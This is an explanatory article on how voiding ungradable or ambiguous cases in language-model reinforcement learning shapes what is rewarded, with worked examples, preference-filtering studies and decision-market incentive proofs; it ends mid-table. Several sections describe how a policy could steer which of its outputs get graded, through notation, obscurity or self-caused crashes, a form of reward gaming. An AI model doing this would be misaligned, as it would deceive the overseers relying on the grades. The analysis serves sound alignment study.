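# How discarding hard-to-judge cases changes what trained AI systems are rewarded for

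## What it means to void a hard case

Language models of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants get much of their final behavior from reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, an overseer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The overseer may be a person, a computer program or another model, and it often cannot tell whether an answer is any good. The answer may break off before it reaches a result, the argument may be beyond the person checking it, or the computer that should have run the test may crash. Such a case is unresolved. A common way to deal with it is to void it, or discard it, so that it contributes no score to training. Because reinforcement learning relies on grades alone, a rule about which answers get a grade could also affect what kind of answer training rewards, though it may have no such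 effect.

### A training loop

Suppose a model is being trained on an algebra problem whose answer is 14. The model, which the technical literature calls the policy, has some probability of writing each possible solution, and training changes those probabilities. It writes eight solutions. A checking program compares the last line of each with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three solutions match.

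The algorithm first subtracts a baseline from each reward. Here the baseline is the group's average, 3/8, or 0.375. The three right solutions therefore score +0.625 and become more likely, while the five wrong ones score −0.375 and become less likely. If all eight had been right, each reward would have equalled the baseline and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes this method as the basis of most open reasoning models. The usual version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Real training runs repeat the loop on a large scale. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on coding and office tasks, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks for every update.

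Most of what people want from a model has no answer key, so the grades have to come from human judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game player and asked which clip was better. Having people judge every attempt was impractical, so the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that learns from the human judgments to predict how good a piece of behaviour is and then grades the policy in their place. People saw less than 1% of what the policy did. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the origins of this approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

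The link between a comparison and a score is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two items. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that best predict the choices people made. Adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero, and a score is good or bad only relative to other scores.

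The contractors also had two ways of not choosing. They could mark the clips as equally good, which the researchers recorded as an even split, or say that they could not compare them, which kept the pair out of the database. An even split trains the reward model to score the two clips more equally, because the formula gives one half only when the scores are equal. A pair left out of the database is not used in training, so the reward model scores those clips by whatever it has learned from other comparisons.

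### Five treatments of an unresolved case

A case is unresolved when the overseer recognises that it cannot grade it. This is different from a wrong grade. A program that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" has resolved the case, but incorrectly. Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were exactly equivalent to the reference answer.

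If the eighth solution to the algebra problem hits the length limit and stops mid-line, the group has three right solutions, four wrong ones and one unresolved. The overseer can discard the unresolved solution, give it a fixed score, count it as a pass, count it as a failure, or send it for better review. The table gives the arithmetic, again with the group average as the baseline.

| Treatment of the eighth solution | Its score | Baseline | Three right | Four wrong | The eighth |
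|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | none | 0.429 | +0.571 | −0.429 | no adjustment |
| Fixed score (here −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.350 | +0.650 | −0.350 | −0.550 |
| Count as a pass | 1 | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 | +0.500 |
| Count as a failure | 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Better review | 1 or 0, by the new verdict | 0.500 or 0.375 | as for a pass or a failure | as for a pass or a failure | +0.500 or −0.375 |

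Discarding an attempt is like voiding a bet when rain stops a match and the bookmaker returns every stake. Zhang and colleagues discard an attempt when the surrounding computer service fails, so it counts towards neither the baseline nor the update. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate everyday applications by writing code. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, they remove spoiled attempts before computing the baseline. The order matters because scoring such an attempt as 0 and then hiding it from the update would leave the baseline in the example at 0.375, and the right solutions would receive a larger push than the seven graded solutions justify.

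A chess player who sits out a round may receive a fixed score of half a point, regardless of how the game would have gone. Pu and colleagues also use a fixed score when they train a model to repair software. An attempt scores −0.2 if the model crashes, runs out of time, produces no repair, or produces one that will not apply to the code. A repair that reaches the tests and fails them scores 0, so an attempt that can't be tested scores lower than a wrong repair.

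Tax returns mostly pass by default, since a return that nobody audits stands as filed. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use the same rule in a theoretical model of one AI system that answers and another that audits. In their model, an unaudited answer earns exactly what an audited and approved answer earns. In an earlier study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), people labelled each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The researchers put off deciding how to treat neutral steps, then tried counting them as positive and as negative, and settled on positive. Their reward model then picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, against 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative. The choice made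 little difference, but they used the reward model only to select among finished solutions from a fixed model. They weren't training a policy that could learn to write more neutral steps.

Some graders count an unresolved case as a failure, as an examiner does by giving no marks for illegible handwriting. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, does this by default with cut-off answers, although its developers worried that it penalizes sound reasoning just for being long. Zhang and colleagues vary the rule by task. When a model acting as a personal assistant exceeds its budget, they score the attempt 0, reasoning that such tasks rarely need so long and that an overrun may well come from repeated tool calls or invalid output. When a model writing code exceeds its budget, they test what it has produced so far and give 80% of the reward that the work earns, so every overrun still gets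 a result.

A system can also give a hard case a second review before discarding it. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a grade when the first checker's score is high, appeals to a second checker when the score is middling, and abstains when it is low. An appealed case enters training only if the second checker agrees with the first and is confident enough. Otherwise, or if the budget for appeals has run out, the model gets no update. The second review therefore reduces the number of unresolved cases, but those that remain are still discarded. In the main experiment, on grade-school mathematics, only about 41% of the proposed updates went through.

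### Whether the model has a hand in it

An overseer can void a case because of something in the task or something in the answer. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

Input-determined voiding depends only on the task set, which the model cannot influence. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of problems for reinforcement learning, leaves out proofs because a proof can take many correct forms and the compilers saw no quick way to verify one written in ordinary language. One filter searches each problem for phrases such as "prove that", and a language model makes a second check. Mistral filtered proofs and multi-part problems out of the training set for its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025) for similar reasons. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) went further and kept only problems with whole-number answers, because it is hard for a program to decide whether two algebraic expressions are equal.

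This sort of voiding changes which tasks the model practises. A model trained on a hundred thousand problems with whole-number answers and no proofs may well be poor at proofs. But on each problem it is given, a right answer still earns more than a wrong one, and nothing the model writes can get the problem removed. This is true even when the filter relied on a model's answers. *rStar2-Agent* kept forum problems only if another model, Qwen3-32B, reached the recorded answer at least twice in sixteen tries. This filtering happened before training began, so the model being trained could not affect which problems were kept.

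Output-determined voiding depends on what the model wrote or did. The clearest example is discarding an answer because it is too long. *DAPO* describes a filter that removes cut-off answers from the update instead of penalizing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run where good answers were often long and routinely hit the limit. A setting that discarded every cut-off answer threw away most of the batch. Each group had too few graded answers left for their grades to differ, and learning stalled without any warning in the logs.

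An answer can also be too obscure to grade. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the policy produced the clips that people compared. If it had moved in ways nobody could understand, people would, in principle, have marked more pairs incomparable and made fewer judgments of its behaviour. The same could happen with a mathematical argument that its reader cannot follow or a program too tangled to review.

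A rough test is whether the case would have been dropped whatever the model wrote. The same difficulty can pass or fail this test, depending on how it is handled. For example, *rStar2-Agent* removed problems involving algebraic expressions that its checker could not reliably compare. If it had kept those problems and discarded only the answers the checker could not read, the model could have used its choice of notation to control whether its work was graded.

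Crashes are hard to classify, and they are common enough to matter. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), an audit of early training attempts at coding tasks found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure of the test environment itself. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers log a reason for each unsuccessful attempt and exclude those that they trace to a collapse of the environment. If more than half of a group survives, they duplicate survivors to bring it back to full size; otherwise they discard the whole group. When the model has no influence over a crash, discarding the attempt is in that respect like leaving out a proof problem. However, a model that runs its own code can also crash the machine. Pu and colleagues score an infinite loop or exhausted memory as a failure when the model caused it, and discard the attempt only when the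 server reports that the fault was its own. They concede that this attribution is a heuristic and that they do not know how to make it exact. If a fault caused by the model were attributed to the server, the attempt would be dropped and the rest of the group would look better than it should. They did not log how many attempts they dropped, so the size of the effect in their runs is unknown.

### Where views part

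Zhang and colleagues describe discarding as routine cleanup that keeps service failures from being counted as the model's mistakes, and so leaves the learning signal unbiased. It is much less clear whether this holds when the model itself, rather than a broken server, made the answer ungradable. Economists have found a similar problem in markets that cancel every bet on an option nobody chose, where the cancellation affects what an honest forecast is worth. The worry for training is that discarding may shift the goal from producing good answers to producing answers that are good when the overseer can grade them.

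If the goal does shift, the direction is not obvious. A model might drift towards answers that go ungraded because they are never penalised, or away from them because they are never rewarded. Working through the update rule is a better guide here than intuition. The evidence is suggestive at best. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, answers grew longer faster when the researchers discarded a larger share of the cut-off ones, but models also write more when longer reasoning helps them.

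Practitioners also disagree about what to do instead. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) favours marking cut-off answers as bad. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that discarding them helped when the length limit was tight but hurt once it was generous. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, doubt that ordinary training data could settle such questions, because it generally does not show which accepted answers were wrong. They would use audits to get extra information, which leaves open how many cases to audit and how to choose them.

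## The case for discarding unclear judgments

A wrong label usually does more harm than a missing one, because an unlabeled pair has no effect on the reward model. Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. Each new label moves the two scores in proportion to the gap between the label and that prediction. The gap is 0.27 for a vote for A, which pushes the scores apart, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which pulls them together. If A really is better, one mistaken vote cancels nearly three correct ones. Once the model gives A a 95% chance, one mistaken vote cancels nineteen correct ones.

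Guessing also does harm. Random labels, like ties, push the two answers' scores closer together. That is fine if the answers are equally good, but if one proof is sound and the other is broken, and the rater can follow neither, the guesses wrongly train the model to treat them as equally good. On this view, overseers who can't tell which answer is better should abstain, spend the time on cases they can judge, and let the model generalise from those.

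However, an unsure rater can still do better than chance. A rater who is right 60% of the time puts the better answer ahead on average, by about 0.4 points, and enough such labels would give the right ranking. Discarding unclear judgments is clearly better only when the labels are no better than chance, or when there are so many clear cases that the doubtful ones add little.

### Ties and incomparable pairs

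Christiano and colleagues distinguished two kinds of doubt when they recorded ties but dropped incomparable pairs. A tie is a resolved case because the rater has looked at both clips and found them about equally good. The researchers noted that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common.

Their instructions made the same distinction. Contractors were to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. Those who judged Atari games had to play the game for five minutes first and avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, so the researchers were trying to reduce the number of unresolved cases before discarding those that remained. To guard against wrong labels, they also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits how much one surprising vote can change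 the scores.

Discarding unclear judgments is awkward in one task, where the policy had to keep a pendulum upright but the pendulum could slide off the side of the screen. The instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tells", but added that a visible pendulum that had not fallen was better than one out of sight. Because of this rule, some pairs that contractors would otherwise have marked "can't tell" counted as losses for the hidden pendulum. Without it, the policy's worst moments could have been left out of the database because its own movements had taken the pendulum off screen. Pairs with both pendulums off screen would still have been discarded.

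### What bad pairs do to a reward model

By 2024 researchers had much larger datasets and good reason to distrust them. One widely used collection, from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who judged the replies only about 63% of the time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the bad labels by training ten reward models on this collection, each with the data in a different order. For each pair of replies, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected reply from its score for the chosen one, then averaged the ten differences. They called this average the preference strength.

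The strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the reply the human had rejected higher, even though they had trained on that human's label. Other pairs had a strength near zero. In one, with a strength of 0.0027, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both replies included a question about what kind of routine the user had in mind.

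The researchers then sorted the training data by strength, cut it into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone:

- Models trained on the weakest two groups did worse than chance on held-out pairs.
- Models trained on the next two groups, where strength was close to zero, scored about 50%.
- The remaining groups all taught the model something useful, but the strongest tenth was not the best. Training on it drove the error on the training pairs quickly to zero, and the researchers think that the model was picking up surface patterns.

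The result for the weakest groups is partly circular. The researchers had selected these pairs because they contradicted what the ten models had learned from the rest, so a model trained on them was bound to disagree with the majority. Labels from a minority with different but sincere tastes would produce the same result, but a separate check makes error the more likely explanation. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, relabelled the held-out pairs and agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

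This is good evidence that wrong labels do damage. It is weaker evidence for discarding ambiguous labels, because training on those alone seems to have taught the model nothing, much as having no labels would. Wang and colleagues did not settle on discarding. They got better results by keeping the weakest pairs and either reversing their labels or softening them so that the model would not become too confident.

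How well these repairs seemed to work depended on the test set. Wang and colleagues tested on the original human labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on only those pairs where the two agreed. Ordinary training did better on the original labels, while the repaired versions were steadier on the other two sets. The researchers conclude that ordinary training was fitting the noise, which is plausible given GPT-4's verdicts. But the third set leaves out disputed pairs by design, so it cannot measure how a reward model handles them.

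A test on a trained policy avoids this problem, because the policy has to answer whatever it is asked. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) sorted pairs by how a reward model's error on them changed over repeated passes through the data. They called pairs robust if the error stayed low, non-robust if the error was high and accuracy was low, and ambiguous if the error swung widely and predictions were close to random. They trained reward models on the full dataset and on half-sized subsets of each kind, used each reward model to train a policy, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with reference answers.

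On prompts that test harmlessness, the policy trained on the robust half won 64.3% of comparisons, against 40.3% for the policy trained on the full dataset. On helpfulness, they won 40.7% and 32.0%. The policy trained on ambiguous pairs lost 47.4% of the helpfulness comparisons, while the full dataset's policy lost 25.0%, so ambiguous pairs appear to be harmful in this experiment. This is fairly direct support for discarding, since the experiment compares keeping the doubtful pairs with dropping them and measures the result on something other than pairs that passed the filter.

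A reward model that picks its own training data tends to keep the pairs that fit its existing mistakes, so it matters which model does the filtering. Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random and compared several filters on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Ordinary training without a filter reached 64.4%, and a model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%. Two models that chose data for each other, working from easy pairs to hard ones, reached 74.4%. This test favors filters, though, because reversing a label at random makes it wrong without making the pair any harder to judge. The experiment shows that filters can catch mistakes, but it provides little evidence about cases that nobody can resolve.

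### Filtering by agreement

The largest gains come from a project that combined filtering with extensive human checking. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part of these, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. If they could not determine which reply was better, they discarded the pair. As in the running example, some of these pairs were replies to a vague question that both asked for clarification and differed only in phrasing.

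The researchers then trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs and used it to filter the millions of pairs that no person had seen. They kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a panel of language models. To check the filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it kept and of the pairs whose labels it would reverse. The researchers repeated the check with weaker filters, including two of their own older reward models.

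| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the label of a kept pair | People agreed that a rejected label should be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the human-guided stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

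A poor filter is of little use. When the older 8-billion-parameter model flagged a label as wrong, people agreed only 57% of the time, so discarding the labels it flagged would remove nearly as many good labels as bad ones. Requiring two weak models to agree did not help. The best filter was much better, but people would still have reversed about one in seven of the labels it kept.

On an early version of the data, reward models trained on unfiltered pairs reached an average benchmark score of 72.2 after eight rounds of collection, while those trained on filtered pairs reached 79.0. Adding back the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 83.0. Models trained on pairs filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance, scored only 74.2.

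These numbers support discarding unclear cases over training on whatever labels exist, but they support improving the judgments at least as much. In a separate experiment, human checking raised the score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two replies, and by 3.2 points when they also had notes on each pair, a detailed protocol and outside tools. The rejected pairs were also useful once someone had worked out that their labels were backwards.

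Another problem is that the benchmarks, like the training data, may favour clear cases. Liu and colleagues read through several test sets and found that the pairs showed a strong preference signal. They suspect that benchmark makers hold their pairs to a higher standard, and that this may partly explain why clean training data helped so much. The main 8-billion-parameter model had its lowest score, 77.3, on the one benchmark of the seven that records real human preferences. Still, the gains carried over to policies. A Llama model's average score across four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9 after training with the new reward model, compared with 34.4 with the better of two older ones.

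*When Data Is the Algorithm* reports a more modest result on tests unrelated to the filter. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five public datasets for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers built a new mixture from all five, keeping a pair only if the prompt was well written and not very easy, the reward model's ranking matched the label, and the chosen reply's score cleared a threshold.

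The mixture was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Across 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, it raised the average score from 53.96 to 54.16 for a Llama model and from 59.56 to 60.48 for a Qwen model. It scored higher on four of six other models and lower on two. The gains are small and can't be attributed to discarding alone, because nearly a third of the mixture came from datasets other than TuluDPO.

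The filter had also changed the mix of tasks in the data. By the researchers' count, questions seeking information fell from 48.6% of TuluDPO to 28.5% of the mixture, and reasoning tasks from 19.0% to 5.8%. (Elsewhere they put the first figure at 38%, which would make the drop smaller.) Scores on coding and instruction following fell for both models. So the researchers put back about 20,000 examples, including some with prompts of only average quality, and the models' average scores rose to 56.04 and 62.05. This second step accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the Llama model's total improvement over TuluDPO. The result suggests that a filter can easily discard more than it should. It doesn't support keeping backward labels, because the restored pairs still had to agree with the reward model.

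### Close calls and weak judges

There is also a mathematical case for clear preferences. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing whatever the learned reward model ranks first. They prove a bound of this form:

regret ≤ c × (squared error of the reward model)^(1/(3 − 2α))

Here c is a constant and α runs from 0 to 1. A higher α means that the best action beats its rival by a narrow margin in fewer situations. If the squared error is 0.01, the bound, ignoring the constant, is about 0.22 at α = 0, 0.1 at α = 0.5 and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. The bound shrinks as α rises because an error in the scores does harm only if it changes which action comes first, and small errors rarely do that when the margins are wide.

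Deleting the close calls from the training set would not give the better bound, because α describes the situations in which the policy has to act, and those stay the same.

The theorem also assumes that people split evenly only when the true rewards are close. If so, an overseer loses little by ignoring an ambiguous pair, such as two equally good requests for clarification. But raters may also split because the work is too hard for them to judge, and then the true rewards could differ enormously. This possibility seems to deserve more attention than the filtering studies give it, because an undecided rater looks the same in both cases.

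Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons between two actions. They made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by giving the first action a 40–60% chance of winning regardless of the true rewards. On a test set with no ambiguous pairs, regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs in training, and the researchers suggest that practitioners may need to filter such pairs out. But they compared ambiguous labels with clear ones, so they didn't test the effect of removing the ambiguous pairs. At the 80% setting, this would have left only about 3,300 comparisons. It would probably still have helped, because the researchers chose the ambiguous pairs at random, so the remaining pairs were a fair sample of the whole.

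### When the case holds

Real filters rarely delete cases at random, so the argument for discarding needs two conditions. One is that the policy being trained does not affect what the filter removes. The four filtering studies from 2024 and 2025 meet this condition in their main experiments, because the preference pairs existed before training began. Their filters did read the responses, but other models had written them, so the new policy could not cause a pair to be removed. For that policy, the voiding was input-determined.

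By contrast, the system's outputs determined which comparisons Christiano and colleagues voided, as they do when overlong answers are discarded. The same would be true of an unchanged filter if a developer applied it to fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gains measured from cleaning a fixed dataset are therefore poor evidence about discarding cases in a live training loop.

The other condition is that the kept cases represent the dropped ones. A reward model scores every kind of answer the policy produces, including kinds the filter removed, and its scores for those will be biased if they differ from the rest in ways that matter. Luo and colleagues' proof requires a version of this condition. Every action must be linked to the others by enough comparisons, because otherwise the estimated rewards may never converge to the true ones, however much data is collected on the other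 actions. Dropping a few thousand pairs of near-identical replies is unlikely to violate the condition, but dropping almost every long proof because no rater could follow one very likely would.

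## Why paying only for tested advice fails to buy honesty

Researchers who study how to pay for forecasts have studied a simple case of the problem of ungraded answers. A decision maker asks an expert what would happen under each of several options, takes one, and sees only how that one turns out, so the forecasts about the other options go ungraded. Between 2010 and 2014, a few computer scientists worked out when the expert has a reason to be honest. In general, the decision maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, and must pay more for forecasts about the options that are unlikely to be chosen.

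### Paying for an honest forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Suppose an expert believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The rule is strictly proper if she expects more money from saying 70% than from saying any other number. A flat payment of $5 for any forecast is not strictly proper because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, she earns the same whether she lies or tells the truth.

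Their examples use the quadratic rule, which is strictly proper:

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σp²

Here p(ω) is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and Σp² is the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. Suppose the expert believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, she is paid 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If she says 90%, she is paid 0.98 if it rains but loses 0.62 if it stays dry, so she expects only 0.50. With two outcomes, a forecast that differs from her belief by d lowers her expected payment by 2d².

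Other rules that look fair can also fail to reward honesty. Suppose the expert's penalty is the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she should exaggerate. The same issue comes up when developers train language models to state how confident they are. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes using proper scoring rules for this training. But according to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some other recent rewards are not proper, including one based on the absolute gap between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

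A prediction market applies a scoring rule to many experts. The market opens with a forecast, and each expert in turn can replace the current forecast with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. She can't affect the score of the old forecast, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. This assumes that she thinks only about her current forecast. An expert who plans to make another one later might mislead the others first and then profit by correcting their forecasts.

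### Bets that are called off

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use markets like this to guide decisions. His April 1996 web page *Policy Markets* gives the example of whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely. People would bet on war in two markets, one where all bets were called off if Clinton lost and one where they were called off if he won. The difference between the two prices would estimate how much his re-election would change the risk of war. Hanson developed the proposal in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets". *My Best Idea*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, traces it to two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision.

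Calling off the bets changes what an honest forecast is worth, even though it seems fair because nobody wins or loses money on a question that will never have an answer. Chen and colleagues show this with the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. She is the last to trade, and the company will choose whichever option has the higher final forecast.

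If she reports honestly, the forecasts become 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company invests in wind. Her expected payment is 0 because the market voids the solar bets, including her correction, and she left the wind forecast unchanged.

Now suppose she reports 1/3 for solar and claims that wind has no chance at all. The company invests in solar, and the market voids the wind bets, so her false forecast costs her nothing. Her payment depends only on solar:

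| What happens to solar | Chance, by her belief | Score of her forecast (1/3) | Score of the old forecast (2/3) | Her payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1/3 | 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 | 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | −2/3 |
| Loss | 2/3 | 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 | +2/3 |

The lie earns her 1/3 × (−2/3) + 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 on average, and leaves the company with a one-in-three chance of profit instead of two in five. This result is perverse because her private information was that solar is a bad investment, and she can profit from it only by getting the company to invest in solar.

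Good news can cause the same trouble. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If she raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's forecast. In both examples, the expert gains by steering the decision towards the option where she can most improve the market's forecast, whether or not it is a good option.

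### The impossibility results

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed these incentives formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They began with a single expert and no market. They show in Theorem 1 that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision maker picks an option by a fixed rule with no randomness.

Suppose the decision maker always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. Ann and Bob both think option A has an 80% chance, but Ann gives option B 50% and Bob gives it 30%. An honest report from either of them leads to A, and the decision maker will see only how A turns out. Since Ann and Bob agree about A, they also agree on the expected payment for each report. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, Ann would expect more from her own report than from Bob's, and Bob would expect more from his than from Ann's. That is impossible if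 they agree on the expected payments, so the scoring rule can't be strictly proper. The argument extends to every decision rule without randomness, because there are always two beliefs that lead to the same option and differ only about another one.

This theorem shows only that the expert may be indifferent about some of what she reports. Being tempted to lie is worse, and Othman and Sandholm have an example of that as well. It uses a logarithmic scoring rule with base-10 logarithms, and the expert expects about 0.70 from honesty and 0.756 from lying. These are the figures for an expert who thinks that one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and who receives 1 plus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she is honest, the decision maker takes the 50% option, and she expects 1 + log 0.5 = 0.70. If she claims that this option has less than a 25%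 chance, the decision maker takes the other, and she expects

0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) = 0.756

She does better because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The scoring rule rewards predictability, so she steers the decision maker towards the more predictable option, although it is half as likely to succeed.

A different scoring rule removes this temptation for a single expert. She receives 2p − p² if the chosen option succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is her forecast of that option's chance of success. If she believes the chance is q and reports it honestly, her expected payment is q². That is 0.25 for the better option and 0.0625 for the worse one, so she wants the decision maker to choose the better one. She still has no reason to be accurate about the rejected options, but the decision maker chooses the better option.

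This repair fails in a market. Othman and Sandholm show in their Theorem 8 that no scoring rule gives every trader a reason to be honest when the decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, restate the example. The market gives option 1 an 80% chance of success and option 2 a 30% chance. A trader agrees about option 1 but believes option 2 has a 75% chance. If she reports 75%, the decision maker still takes option 1, and she earns nothing for a large and useful correction. If she reports 81%, the decision maker takes option 2, and she earns money for improving the forecast for that option.

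Under the scoring rule above, her expected gain is the drop in squared error, 0.45² − 0.06², which is about 0.20. (Chen and Kash print about 0.15, but their figures give 0.20.) The lie is also safe, because she breaks even if someone moves the market back and the decision maker takes option 1 after all.

Chen and Kash conclude that the market may get stuck at the wrong price. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by lowering option 2 to 75%, because the decision maker would then take option 1 and her bet would be void. She could make a tiny profit by lowering it from 81% to just above 80%, but the decision maker would still choose the wrong option. Chen and Kash add that traders who disagree with each other could get the market moving again. For example, a trader who believes the chances are 79% and 74% would have a reason to change at least one of the two forecasts.

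The market differs from the single expert because a trader's payment subtracts the old forecast's score. She can't affect that score in an ordinary prediction market, but in a decision market her report helps decide which of the old forecasts her payment is measured against, and she would prefer a bad one.

### Every option needs some chance of a test

Chen and colleagues' 2014 article gives the general condition. A decision rule has full support if, whatever the market's final forecast, the decision maker has a nonzero chance of taking each option. Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a payment formula strictly proper together if an expert's expected payment doesn't depend on how the decision maker ends up choosing and is highest only when the expert reports her belief.

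Their Theorem 4.1 says that this requires full support, and the proof is the Ann and Bob argument with randomness allowed. Suppose that, for some final forecast P*, option b has no chance. Take two beliefs, Q and Q′, that differ only about b. The expected payment for any report is a sum over the options, in which each option's term is multiplied by the chance of taking it:

expected payment = Σₐ R(P*, a) × Σ_ω Q(a, ω) × (payment if a is taken and ω happens)

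The term for b is zero under both beliefs, because R(P*, b) = 0. The other terms are also the same under both, because Q and Q′ agree about the other options. So every report has the same expected payment under both beliefs, and the best report for an expert who believes Q is also the best for one who believes Q′. That report can't be honest for both. As the researchers put it, experts "have no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested".

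Full support is also enough, provided the payments are adjusted to match. Take any strictly proper scoring rule S, and divide the score by the chance that the decision maker would take the option:

payment = S(forecast for a, ω) / R(P, a)

The expert's expected payment is then

Σₐ R(P, a) × Σ_ω Q(a, ω) × S(forecast for a, ω) / R(P, a) = Σₐ Σ_ω Q(a, ω) × S(forecast for a, ω)

The expert receives the payment for option a with probability R(P, a), and that payment was divided by R(P, a), so the two cancel in her expected payment. Her expected payment is then the sum of what she would expect from separate prediction markets, one for each option, all of which pay out. Because this sum doesn't depend on the decision, she gains nothing by steering it and does best by making each forecast honestly. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting and use it to get unbiased averages from samples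 in which some cases were more likely to appear than others.

Chen and colleagues also prove that every strictly proper arrangement for a market contains the same division by the chance of the action. With a single expert, there are narrow exceptions. One rule in Chen and Kash's paper picks each option with a chance proportional to its reported probability of success, so it never picks an option reported as hopeless, yet a strictly proper payment still exists. But any forecast that rules out an option has other forecasts arbitrarily close to it that leave every option a chance, and the researchers doubt that the exceptions are of much practical use.

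### A little randomness is not enough

Othman and Sandholm warned that a small chance of choosing at random doesn't help on its own to keep experts honest, although occasional audits keep taxpayers honest. The energy company example shows why. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. The table gives the expert's expected payment for an honest report and for the lie that wind has no chance.

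| Arrangement | Honest report | Lie about wind |
|---|---|---|
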